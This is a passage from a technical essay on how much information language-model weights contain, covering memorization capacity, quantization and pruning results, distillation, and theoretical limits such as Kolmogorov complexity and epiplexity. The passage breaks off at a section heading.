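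This result gives a lower bound on the length of the network's description. Suppose someone picks one of 2^B equally likely datasets and trains a network to reproduce it perfectly. Different datasets require different weights, so there are at least 2^B possible settings of the weights, and specifying one takes at least B bits on average. Allen-Zhu and Li prove a version of this that allows for errors. The data has to be random because an engineer could build any single fixed dataset into the network's design, and the weights wouldn't need to store it.

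A network with 16-bit weights that holds 2 bits of random facts per weight therefore can't be compressed by more than a factor of eight, by any method, without losing some of those facts.

Networks modelled on Llama and Mistral, two more recent families of open models, also reached the 2-bit figure. So did networks without MLP layers, although researchers often regard these layers, which process each token separately, as the place where a language model stores its facts.

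Allen-Zhu and Li also tested a mixture-of-experts network, in which each token passes through only some of many parallel blocks. It used 8.8% of its weights on any one token, yet an ordinary network's capacity per weight was only 1.3 times as high. A weight that is idle on most inputs may therefore still store information that no other weight stores.

Networks rounded to 8 bits per weight kept practically all their facts, even when they were already at the limit of 2 bits of facts per weight. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per weight, a loss of about two thirds. Four bits should have been enough to hold 2 bits of facts, so this drop may reflect the rounding method more than a shortage of space. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit networks may require rounding during training.

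### Random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used data with no meaning at all. They trained small networks on strings of 64 tokens, choosing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each string 704 bits. There are no patterns to learn, so if a network's loss on its training strings drops below 11 bits per token, it must have memorised something:

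bits memorised = (number of strings × 704) − total loss on those strings

A network with 6.86 million weights memorised at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to roughly 36,000 strings. Networks memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total memorised levelled off and the network recalled each string less well. For the largest datasets, the total was still below this maximum when training ended, and the researchers expected it to keep rising with more training.

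Across 16 networks trained with 16-bit weights, capacity averaged 3.51 bits per weight and ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. Repeating the training with 32-bit weights raised the average only to 3.83, so 16 extra bits of storage per weight added about a third of a bit of capacity.

Other experiments give different figures. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), small networks stored 2.9 bits per weight when they memorised a random table that assigned a number from 1 to 512 to each pair of such numbers. When training changed only the embeddings (the weights that convert tokens to and from the network's internal signals), they stored 0.4 bits per trainable weight. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), transformers of six widths memorised random labels, and each extra weight added only about 0.8 bits of capacity.

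| What the network memorised | Bits per weight | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented people, 1,000 exposures | 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| The same, 100 exposures | 1 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| Random strings, 16-bit weights | 3.5 | Morris and colleagues |
| Random strings, 32-bit weights | 3.8 | Morris and colleagues |
| A random table of numbers | 2.9 | *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* |
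| Random labels | 0.8 | *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which proposes estimating the number of weights in a closed model from the facts it can recall, summarizes earlier work as finding 2 to 4 bits per weight. The spread in the table suggests that no single constant applies to every task. But wherever the researchers compared networks of different sizes, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights. If most of the added weights had been useless, capacity would have grown more slowly.

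### What happens with real text

A network that can store 3.5 bits per weight may store less when it trains on ordinary text. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with web pages. To separate memorised details from general knowledge of language, they counted only the bits that a network saved beyond those saved by a reference network trained on much more text.

The networks memorised details of their training text until they reached capacity. Beyond that point, they memorised less about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones. Loss on new text rose as the amount of training data approached capacity, then dropped quickly once the data exceeded it. Maddox and colleagues explained the same rise and fall in terms of flat regions of the loss. Morris and colleagues suggest that a network which can no longer memorise each passage separately has to share information between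 passages, which produces general patterns.

Large language models are far past that point. At 3.6 bits each, 8 billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. That is about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens, or about an eighth of a bit for a 64-token passage. Morris and colleagues fitted a formula for how accurately a model's loss on a passage can be used to tell whether the passage was in its training data. For models with 100 or more training tokens per weight, the formula predicts accuracy no better than chance on an average passage.

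If these models are full, the average passage takes up very little of their capacity, and the rest would have to hold general patterns and facts that recur in many passages. The experiment doesn't measure how many bits the general patterns take up, so the fall in memorised detail is compatible with a network that stays full or one that has room to spare.

### Why these counts are lower bounds

The number of bits a network can be shown to recall is a lower bound on what its weights hold. A network that can give a person's birth date must also be able to recognise names, find the right fact and form an English sentence. The 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured do not include the information these abilities require.

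Their experiments also show that other content uses capacity. Capacity for facts fell slightly when each person had only one fixed biography, which they attribute to the networks memorising how the sentences were arranged. It also fell slightly when another language model wrote the biographies and added irrelevant details.

Training may also fail to find the weights that would store the most, so the capacity of a network of a given size could be higher than anyone has measured. Morris and colleagues therefore describe their figures as lower bounds. The test can also miss facts that an individual network has stored, since the network may produce a fact in response to one prompt but not another.

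For a network at its measured limit, the description length is at least the number of bits it recalls and at most the size of its file. The lower bound is about 2 or 3.5 bits per weight, and the upper bound is 16. The networks that learned biographies worked as well when their weights were rounded from 16 bits to 8, so at least half of each file was redundant and their upper bound falls to 8. These experiments can't show how much of the remaining range, from 2 to 8 bits, encodes useful computation and how much makes no difference.

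### Longer training and rounding

If longer training packs more information into the weights, networks should become harder to compress the longer they train. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), using networks with 30 million to 220 million weights. They trained each size on several amounts of text, from 1.5 billion to 26 billion tokens, then rounded the finished weights and measured the rise in loss. The smallest network trained on the most text had nearly 900 training tokens per weight.

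The rise in loss fitted this formula:

added loss = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C, a, b and c are positive constants. Rounding did more harm to networks trained on more text and less to networks with more weights. The fitted values of a and b were similar, so the damage depends mostly on the number of tokens per weight. If both were one half, raising tokens per weight from 20 to 2,000 would multiply the added loss by ten. Two other rounding methods gave the same pattern.

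Past a certain point, extra training improved the original network but made the version with rounded weights worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training compresses more information into the weights, so disturbing them does more harm.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern in Pythia and in larger open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Networks with few training tokens for their size lost much less from rounding than fully trained ones. This weakens some of the evidence for redundancy. The Pythia copies that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues rounded to 4 bits were trained on only about 20 tokens per weight, so the results may not carry over to a model trained on nearly 2,000.

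The rise in damage from rounding has at least two possible explanations besides the weights holding more information. One is that training widens the range of the weights. A simple rounding scheme with 16 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1 leaves gaps of 0.13. If training pushes one weight out to 4, the scheme has to cover −4 to 4, and the gaps grow to 0.53. Rounding errors then become about four times as large across all the weights, even though the network may hold almost no extra information. Practical methods reduce this problem by rounding weights in small groups, but they don't remove it.

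The other explanation is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it during a run. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* explains its results by the size of recent changes in the weights. Early in training the weights are still changing a lot, so a small shift from rounding makes little difference. Later they vary only within a narrow range, and rounding pushes them outside it. But a falling learning rate would also narrow that range, whether or not the network was running out of capacity.

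This is a particular problem when researchers compare copies of a network saved at different points in one run, because the later copies have both more training and a lower learning rate. Kumar and colleagues partly avoid it by training a separate network for each amount of text and rounding its weights only at the end, but a longer run may still include more steps at a low learning rate. A cleaner test would hold the amount of text fixed and change only the learning-rate schedule.

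Even if rounding damages long-trained networks more because their weights hold more information, this shows only that rounding has become a less effective way to shorten the network's description. A better method might still find a short one. The result is evidence against the idea that a long-trained network has many spare digits that rounding can remove without harm.

### Full but inefficient

A network can use every weight and still use each one inefficiently. Suppose a network stores one bit per weight, in the sign, and the weight's magnitude makes no difference. If the weights are saved at 16 bits each, the file is 16 times larger than it needs to be. Someone testing the network by pruning would still conclude that it was full, because deleting any weight loses a bit.

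Kumar and colleagues found something in between when they rounded weights throughout training. The resulting networks performed like unrounded networks with fewer weights:

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/g))

P is again the number of bits per weight, and g is a fitted constant. If g were 2.5, for example, a network trained with 4-bit weights would perform like one with 80% as many full-precision weights. At 8 bits the figure would be 96%, and at 16 bits over 99%. The first few bits of each weight provide most of its capacity, which agrees with how little capacity Morris and colleagues gained by going from 16 bits to 32.

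The filled-capacity argument may therefore hold for the number of weights but not the number of bits. At the measured limit of 3.6 bits per weight, an 8-billion-weight network would hold 3.6 GB of content in a 16 GB file. The file could then shrink by a factor of up to 4.4, and perhaps much less once the bits needed to use that content are counted.

The argument also assumes that training fills the available capacity, and there seem to be enough facts to fill it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about a trillion weights. English Wikipedia and English textbooks would take far fewer. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that together they contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which 7 billion weights could hold.

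However, a network needs many exposures to each fact, as well as enough facts, to fill its capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with seven times as much text about other invented people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared in training. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the networks stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than without the extra text, or about 0.05 bits per weight. They also learned almost nothing about the other people. Training left most of their capacity unused, even though there was plenty to memorise.

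After 1,000 exposures to the useful facts, capacity with the extra text was only 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without it. Adding a marker at the start of each useful biography cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. A long training run on real text repeats many facts thousands of times, so it may fill a network much more than the harshest of these tests did. How full the network gets will depend on how often facts recur and how easy they are to distinguish from other text.

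Rare facts also make little difference to the average loss. Suppose 1 billion of a network's 8 billion weights store facts that each occur 100 times in the training text, at the 1 bit per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for that number of exposures. Each stored bit reduces the total loss by at most one bit every time its fact occurs, or at most 100 billion bits for all the facts together. Over 15 trillion tokens, that is less than 0.007 bits per token. At a tolerance of 0.01 bits per token, these weights would count as redundant, even though the network would lose the facts without them.

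## How far networks have been shrunk, and what was lost

The most direct test of redundancy is to shrink a working language model and measure how much worse it performs. Engineers also want smaller models because they run faster. When a model generates text for a few users at a time, the computer has to read every weight from memory for each token, so halving the bits per weight roughly doubles the speed, as Balın (2026) explains in *Computed Permutation Trellis Coding*.

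### How modern rounding works

The simplest way to quantize a network is to move each weight to the nearest allowed value. Modern methods aim instead to preserve what each layer computes. The engineer first runs a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the network and records the inputs to each layer. In *Rethinking Residual Errors in Compensation-based LLM Quantization* (2026), the sample is 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens.

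The software then works through the layers one at a time. If W is a layer's matrix of weights, Ŵ is the rounded version and x is a recorded signal, the goal is to keep this quantity small:

error = average of ‖Wx − Ŵx‖² over the recorded signals

A weight that usually multiplies a weak signal can therefore take a coarser value than one that multiplies a strong signal.

Rounding errors can also cancel each other out. GPTQ, which *BCJR-QAT* (2026) credits with making this layer-by-layer approach dominant, rounds the columns of a matrix in order, adjusting the remaining columns after each one to compensate for the error. Suppose a unit adds two inputs that are nearly always equal, each with a weight of 0.4, and the only allowed values are 0 and 1. Plain rounding sets both weights to 0, so the inputs no longer affect the output. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the second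 to get 0.8, and rounds that to 1. The weights then add up to 1, which is much closer to the original total of 0.8 than 0 is.

A few very large weights would still force the allowed values far apart. Many recent methods avoid this by rotating the matrix before rounding it. Each new weight is a sum of all the old ones, some with their signs flipped, so the large values spread out and the weights closely follow a Gaussian bell curve. The network reverses the rotation when it runs, so the rotation itself doesn't change what the network computes.

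For independent Gaussian values, information theory gives the smallest possible average squared error at R bits per value:

D(R) = σ² · 2^(−2R) = σ² / 4^R

Here σ² is the variance of the values. Each extra bit cuts the error by a factor of four, so the minimum error is 1/16 of the variance at 2 bits, 1/64 at 3 bits and 1/256 at 4 bits.

No method that rounds weights one at a time can reach this limit. At 4 bits per weight, the best such method has the same error as an ideal code at 3.36 bits. Balın does better by encoding neighbouring weights together. The decoder computes each weight from the last 16 bits it has read, only four of which are new, so each bit affects several weights. The encoder searches for the sequence of bits that brings the whole block closest to its original values. The resulting error equals that of an ideal code at 3.93 bits.

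So for weights that look like independent Gaussian values, a better rounding format could save only about 0.07 bits per weight, or 70 megabytes in the 8-billion-weight example. Larger savings would have to come from exploiting patterns among the weights, which a rotation can hide but not remove, or from allowing errors that don't affect the output.

### Results at 4, 3 and 2 bits

Balın applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, without retraining. The table gives the rise in loss on C4, a collection of web pages, and the average score on five short tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The file sizes are for the 8-billion-weight example with every weight rounded.

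| Bits per weight | File size | Added loss (bits per token) | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | 0 | 71.4% |
| 4 | 4 GB | 0.011 | 71.3% |
| 3 | 3 GB | 0.049 | 70.5% |
| 2 | 2 GB | 0.26 | 67.4% |

At a tolerance of about 0.01 bits per token, three quarters of the file is redundant, even though Meta trained the model on nearly 2,000 tokens per weight. Networks trained for that long should be among the hardest to round.

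Real files are somewhat larger than the table's figures because engineers usually round only the matrices inside the layers and keep the embeddings at 16 bits. In Llama 3.1 8B, the embeddings have about 1.05 billion weights and take up 2.1 GB. The three rounded files would then be about 5.6, 4.7 and 3.8 GB.

A larger network doesn't always lose less from rounding. On C4, the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 lost less than the smaller one at every setting. On Wikipedia articles it lost more (0.048 bits per token at 4 bits, compared with 0.014). This may be because it had memorised more of Wikipedia and so had more detail to lose. The trend towards easier rounding that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues found in Pythia may therefore depend on the text used to measure it.

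At 2 bits per weight, the damage from rounding depends heavily on the method. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports results for a 3-billion-weight Llama model rounded to just over 2 bits per weight. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text (2 raised to the power of the loss measured in bits) rose from 11 to 358 with GPTQ, but only to 23 with a newer method. So when a network fails after rounding, the cause may be the method rather than a lack of spare capacity.

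van der Ouderaa, van Baalen and colleagues (2026), in *Leech Lattice Vector Quantization for Efficient LLM Compression*, obtained some of the best 2-bit results by rounding weights in groups of 24. They then adjusted a small set of scaling factors by training on about 52 million tokens. This table compares each original network with its best 2-bit version after that training. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%.

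| Network | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | MMLU | Common-sense tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.11 → 5.33 | 45.7% → 38.0% | 70.4% → 68.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.75 → 6.99 | 65.5% → 55.7% | 74.6% → 70.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.99 → 7.59 | 74.9% → 69.6% | 74.0% → 72.3% |

In all three networks, the exam score fell by more than the common-sense score. The 2-bit version of Qwen predicts Wikipedia text better than the original, probably because of the extra training, yet it scores over 5 points lower on the exam.

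### Ternary weights

A ternary weight can take only three values, such as −1, 0 and 1, so it needs at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The 8-billion-weight example would shrink to 1.6 GB.

Converting an ordinary trained network to this form severely damages it. *PT²-LLM* (2025) converted Llama 3 8B without retraining and reports a perplexity of 32 on Wikipedia text. *LBLLM* (2026) reports 6.1 for the original model, so the conversion added about 2.4 bits of loss per token.

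Training with ternary weights from the start works much better. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that a network from their BitNet b1.58 family, with 2 billion weights and trained on 4 trillion tokens, performed about as well as ordinary networks of similar size. This suggests that 16-bit weights are unnecessary for the abilities they tested. It doesn't show that an existing 16-bit network has a ternary equivalent, because training can arrange the weights quite differently when only three values are available.

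Limiting precision must also reduce how much knowledge a network can store. A ternary weight can't hold the 2 bits of facts per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in 16-bit networks at their peak, let alone the 3.5 bits of random text that Morris and colleagues measured. Two networks can have similar test scores even if one can store far fewer facts.

Going below three values seems to be harder still. In *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers further trained networks of up to 8 billion weights while rounding the weights. Performance followed a steady trend from 16 bits per weight to 2, then dropped abruptly at 1 bit.

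### Removing weights and layers

Pruning tests whether a connection is needed at all, whereas rounding tests only whether the fine digits of its weight matter. The difference can matter to someone trying to understand a network, because a heavily pruned copy has fewer connections to explain, while a 4-bit copy still has all 8 billion.

In 2023 Elias Frantar and Dan Alistarh reported that their pruning method, SparseGPT, could remove 50 to 60% of the weights from very large language models with little rise in perplexity. With half its weights removed, the example network still takes up 9 GB (including the map of which weights remain), more than twice the size of a 4-bit copy.

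Pruning reduces accuracy more as it removes more weights. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) cites a comparison by Zhou and colleagues of six models with 0.5 to 3.8 billion weights. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduced accuracy by at most 5.6%, while removing 75% of the weights reduced it by up to 48%. Both methods keep a quarter of the original bits, but the pruned file must also record which weights were kept.

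The Gaussian rule helps explain the gap. If weights follow a bell curve, setting the half closest to zero to exactly zero produces a squared error of 7% of the variance, more than ideal rounding to 2 bits would. Doing the same to the closest three quarters produces an error of 28%, about 70 times the minimum for 4-bit rounding. Real pruning methods reduce the damage by adjusting the remaining weights, but they start from a much larger error than rounding does.

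Combining weight removal with rounding saves less space than it might seem. If an engineer removes half the weights from a model with 8 billion and rounds the rest to 4 bits, the remaining weights take up 2 GB, and the map of which weights were kept takes up another 1 GB. Rounding all the weights to 3 bits also gives a 3 GB file, without removing any.

Whole layers can also be removed. Each layer in a language model adds its output to a running signal, so later layers still receive usable input if an earlier one is missing. In 2024, Andrey Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of neighbouring layers from several open models and briefly retrained the remaining layers. Accuracy on question-answering tests changed little until they had removed a large share of the layers, up to half in the most robust model. Removing half the layers from a network like Llama 3.1 8B would leave a file of about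 9 GB. However, those tests require only short answers, and a network might need the missing layers for longer calculations.

### What a small average loss can hide

All these results depend on how much damage one accepts and how one measures it. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* sets the tolerance at 0.5 nats per token, or 0.72 bits, because the Pythia models' loss starts to rise sharply around there. Balın's 2-bit Llama would be well within that tolerance, adding 0.26 bits of loss on web text, but its average test score fell by 4 points.

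The MDL standard allows the example network slightly less than 0.01 bits of added loss per token at 4 bits. If rounding affects it as it did Llama, the 4-bit file exceeds that limit and is worse than the original. If each extra bit continues to cut the added loss by a factor of four, the shortest total over 10 trillion training tokens comes at about 6 bits per weight:

| Bits per weight | Weights (billion bits) | Added text cost (billion bits) | Sum (billion bits) |
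|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 0 | 128 |
| 6 | 48 | 7 | 55 |
| 4 | 32 | 115 | 147 |

The right file size for the same network could therefore be 6 GB under MDL, 4 GB for everyday use, or 2 GB for someone who needs only rough competence on simple tests.

Average loss is also a poor guide to which abilities a network has lost. Singh and colleagues tested this by asking 27 compressed models, with 0.35 to 14 billion weights, to define 429 rare English words and use each in a sentence. At the strongest compression, about 2.6 bits per weight, models with under 2 billion weights lost 20 to 67% of the definitions they had previously got right. Most models above 3 billion weights kept nearly all of theirs.

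The smaller models often still used words they could no longer define. One model correctly described a dirge as a mournful song before compression. Afterwards, it output that "dirge" was not an English word, but still wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe".

The rise in perplexity didn't show which compressed models had lost many definitions. One model lost 44% of its definitions when its perplexity rose by 48%, while another lost only 4% when its perplexity rose by 45%. These increases equal 0.56 and 0.53 bits per token, which are too close for any limit on average loss to usefully separate the two models. With the most common version of the 4-bit format, the researchers found no clear loss of definitions in any model with at least 1 billion weights.

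*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall at 4 bits in Llama 3 8B and two Qwen models. The losses were again mostly small, but greater in the smaller Qwen model and for types of fact that the original network recalled less reliably. They could also be larger on questions that combine two facts. To name the birthplace of a novel's author, for example, a network must first recall the author. Rounding reduced performance on this first step by as much as 30%, compared with an average of about 4% on the second.

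Compression doesn't always remove rare facts first. Singh and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues, who tested eleven compression methods on three models of 8 to 9 billion weights and found that accuracy fell more on questions about popular subjects than on questions about obscure ones. *OWL* (2025) reports that rounding Llama 3.1 8B to 4 or 8 bits changed its scores on filling in missing names in book passages by at most 0.7 points, whether the passages were in English or in translation.

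A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a fact has disappeared from the weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between facts a model has stored and facts it can recall when asked directly. It estimates that Gemini 3 Pro, a large Google model, stores 94.5% of the rare facts tested and 99.5% of the popular ones, but the gap between rare and popular facts is much wider for recall. Compression might therefore damage a model's ability to recall a fact while leaving the fact stored in its weights. The result is the same for someone using the model, but the distinction matters when estimating how much information the compressed model contains.

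Automatic tests can miss damage in languages other than English. Singh and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Marchisio and colleagues in which compression reduced Japanese scores by 1.7% on automatic benchmarks, but by 16% when people judged answers to realistic requests. Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. In tests of social bias on 50 quantized models, Hua and colleagues found that up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same.

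Small errors are more likely to matter in long reasoning. If compression adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal mistake at each step, a 10-step solution has a 99% chance of avoiding one, but a 1,000-step solution has only a 37% chance. This is only an illustration, because real models can notice and correct some mistakes. But there is some evidence that reasoning is especially sensitive to compression. Singh and colleagues report that Zhou and colleagues compared 293 quantized versions of Qwen and Llama models and found that precision was the main limit on reasoning, while calibration set size was the main limit on memorised knowledge.

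These findings partly support both sides of the dispute. Ordinary 16-bit files are highly redundant for most everyday uses, and even careful tests show little damage at 4 bits per weight in networks of moderate size. But whether a 2-bit file "does the same job" often depends on which jobs the researchers tested.

### Smaller networks that match larger ones

Training a new network can reveal redundancy that rounding and pruning miss, because those methods have to stay close to an existing set of weights.

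Distillation is one way to train a small network. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next in the text. Distillation also trains the small network to match the probabilities that a larger one gave to every possible token. These probabilities indicate which other tokens were plausible. In 2019 researchers at Hugging Face used distillation to make DistilBERT, which had 40% fewer weights than the language model BERT and kept about 97% of its score on a set of language tests.

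Better training methods and data have also made small networks more capable. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures this progress by capability density. A model's density is the estimated number of weights a model from a reference family would need to reach the same test scores, divided by the number of weights the model actually has. A model with 8 billion weights that performs like a 16-billion-weight reference model has a density of 2. The researchers found that the density of the best open models grew exponentially. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives the doubling time as about 3.5 months.

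That rate may overstate the progress. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* illustrates it with a 7-billion-weight model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-weight model from 2023 on MMLU. That tenfold reduction over about three years is a doubling roughly every 11 months, whereas doubling every 3.5 months would give a reduction of over a thousandfold. *Densing Law of LLMs* acknowledges that common benchmarks can't measure a model's absolute ability, and developers may also train newer models on material that resembles the tests.

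Even the slower rate implies a lot of redundancy. At 16 bits per weight, the older model takes up 140 GB and the newer one 14 GB. If both perform equally well on an exam, the older model was at least ten times larger than it needed to be for that exam. Rounding the newer model's weights to 4 bits would widen the gap to about forty times, with a small loss of accuracy.

The smaller file may not contain everything the larger one did. Better training can fit general skills into fewer weights, but unrelated facts don't compress, and the number a network can store grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights.

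*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested this difference by putting 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If knowledge per weight had followed the densing law, models of a given size would have gained about 15 percentage points a year. The measured gain was under 2 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult scientific reasoning, models of a given size gained about 24 points a year.

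The test counts a refusal to answer as a failure, so it could underestimate what newer models know if they refuse more often. But the contrast with reasoning is large, and SimpleQA, a separate test of short factual questions, also showed almost no gain at a given size. In the same study, accuracy on the factual questions rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in weights. On that trend, the 7-billion-weight model that matches its 70-billion-weight predecessor on MMLU would still score about 16 points lower on those questions.

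## Estimating the theoretical minimum

If an engineer shrinks a 16 GB file to 4 GB and the network works as well as before, at least 12 GB of the original file was redundant. The 4 GB file may still be redundant even if every attempt to shrink it fails, because somebody may find a better method. A compressed file therefore gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, and estimating how far the minimum lies below that limit requires theory.

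### Why nobody can prove a minimum

No general method can find the shortest program that prints a given file. Trying every program in order of length fails because some programs run forever, and no general method can distinguish these from slow ones. Shaw and colleagues note that the search becomes possible if it skips any program that exceeds a fixed limit on time and memory. The length of the program it finds is then an upper bound on the true minimum. Raising the limit can lower this bound but never raise it, and there is no general way to tell when the bound has stopped falling.

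Mathematical proof doesn't help much either. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin proved that every formal system (a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof) has a limit L such that the system can't prove that any particular string has a Kolmogorov complexity above L. Suppose a system could prove that some string has a complexity above a million bits. A program could search all possible proofs in order until it found one that establishes this for some string, then print that string. The program needs little more than a proof checker and the number one million, so it is far shorter than a million bits. But if the proof were correct, no program that short could print the string, so a system that proves only true statements can't contain such a proof.

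The limit is roughly the length of that search program, which Finzi and colleagues, citing Chaitin, write is often no more than a few thousand bits. So nobody can prove that the 128 billion bits of an 8-billion-weight network take more than a few thousand bits to describe, even though nearly all strings of that length do.

Chaitin's result does allow lower limits on averages, such as Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per weight for networks trained on random facts. The facts in web text don't come from a known distribution, so the same argument doesn't give a lower limit for a network trained on web text.

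Training may not find a solution with a short description even when one exists. Shaw and colleagues built by hand a set of weights that solves an algorithmic task and has a short description. Their measure of description length correctly favoured these weights, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find a solution that simple.

Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that a common training penalty would favour short programs if training could find the best possible network. The penalty is weight decay, which discourages large weights. The proof covers looped networks, which apply the same layers over and over and can in principle run any program. If such a network stores its weights at a fixed precision, with a gap of δ between allowed values, then for complicated functions

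min Σ |w|^p / δ^p ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

The minimum is over all networks that compute f, and the penalty raises each weight to the power p. The logarithm appears because a nonzero weight carries most of its information in its position among the zeros. A function whose shortest program takes a million bits would need roughly 50,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size, each conveying about 20 bits through its position. But the theorem describes only the best possible network, and Musat leaves open whether training gets close to it.

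### AlphaZero and unlimited computation

Even a perfect measurement of Kolmogorov complexity might not be very informative. The chess program AlphaZero has megabytes of weights, but a short training recipe reproduces them, so by this measure they contain almost no information beyond the rules of chess. Finzi and colleagues consider this conclusion plainly wrong, because AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and the relative values of the pieces.

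The same problem affects descriptions that only have to match AlphaZero's playing strength. A program of a few lines could play perfectly by following every possible game to its end, but no computer could finish the calculation. Because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, this program counts as a good replacement for the weights. In practice, the weights are valuable because they store the results of thousands of hours of computing.

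### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues therefore limit the running time. They consider only programs that can calculate the probability of a dataset X, and draw samples like it, within T steps. Among these they choose the program P* with the shortest two-part code, as MDL does:

P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

E stands for the average over datasets from the same source. S_T is the epiplexity, the number of bits of structure that an observer with this much computing time can use. H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the number of bits that still look random to that observer. A string of coin flips has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best model is a one-line program that gives every string the same probability. The alternating string 0101… is low in both. The output of a good pseudorandom generator looks nearly all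 random to that observer, even though a short program produces it.

They tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so it takes 8 bits to specify one. The researchers trained networks to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict the result and needed little information to do so. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so the data looked entirely random to them. Under rule 54, they kept improving and learned much more structure. With unlimited time, all three rules have equally short descriptions.

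In a further experiment with rule 54, the shortest description changed as computation increased. One type of network predicted the final row directly, and another wrote out the rows in between. At small compute budgets, the direct type gave the shorter total code, and its epiplexity grew with computation, probably because it was learning more patterns that let it skip steps. Past a certain budget, the step-by-step type gave the shorter total code and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because this type had learned the rule itself. Finzi and colleagues expect such a drop to be unusual. They think more computation usually reveals more structure in natural data at realistic budgets.

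### How to estimate epiplexity

No one can search through all programs within a time limit, so the researchers search only through neural networks. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and using it to predict M tokens takes about 2NM. For each budget, they look for the combination of N and D that gives the shortest total code.

They estimate the length of the model in two ways. The quicker one uses the area between the prequential loss curve and its final level as the estimate, and requires only an ordinary training run. One of its weaknesses is that a program of the estimated length might not run within the time limit.

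With the refitted Chinchilla constants, the quick method gives about 305 billion bits of structure for 10 trillion tokens of text. This assumes unlimited computation, but the model must still be a network of this kind. The estimate is about 1% of the 30 trillion bits the text takes up at 3 bits per token. It is also more than twice the size of an 8-billion-weight file, so it can't be a tight estimate of what such a network holds.

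*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the more rigorous method, requential coding, in full. A training recipe normally has to include the training text, most of which is unpredictable detail. But a network trained on one sample of text usually works about as well as one trained on another sample from the same source, so the sender can choose whichever suitable text has the shortest description.

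The method uses two networks, a student, which the receiver will rebuild, and a teacher, which only the sender has. It repeats these steps:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate texts, using a random seed that the sender and receiver share.
2. The sender picks a candidate by a rule that makes the chosen texts follow the teacher's probabilities, and sends only its number.
3. The receiver regenerates that candidate, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.
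4. The sender trains the teacher further on real text.

Suppose the student considers four words equally likely to come next. With the prequential code, sending the actual word costs 2 bits. If the teacher agrees with the student, any of the four words will do, so the sender can accept the first candidate at almost no cost. If the teacher rules out two of the words, about half the candidates are acceptable, and the choice costs about 1 bit. In general the cost is close to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the teacher's probabilities Q are from the student's probabilities P:

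KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) · log₂( Q(x) / P(x) )

The expected length of the whole code is at most the sum of KL + 2 log₂(1 + KL) + 5.21 over all batches of text. For example, if the two networks differ by 0.05 bits per token, the KL term for a batch of 500,000 tokens is 25,000 bits, and the last two terms add only about 34.

No one could send such a batch, because the sender would have to try about 2^25,000 candidates. The researchers instead measure the code's length by drawing texts directly from the teacher and adding up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. A practical code would be longer. If the sender split the batch into pieces with a divergence of 10 bits each, finding each piece would take only about 1,000 candidates, but by the same formula each piece could require up to 22 bits. Decoding takes little computation by comparison, about as much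 as one training run.

### About one bit per weight

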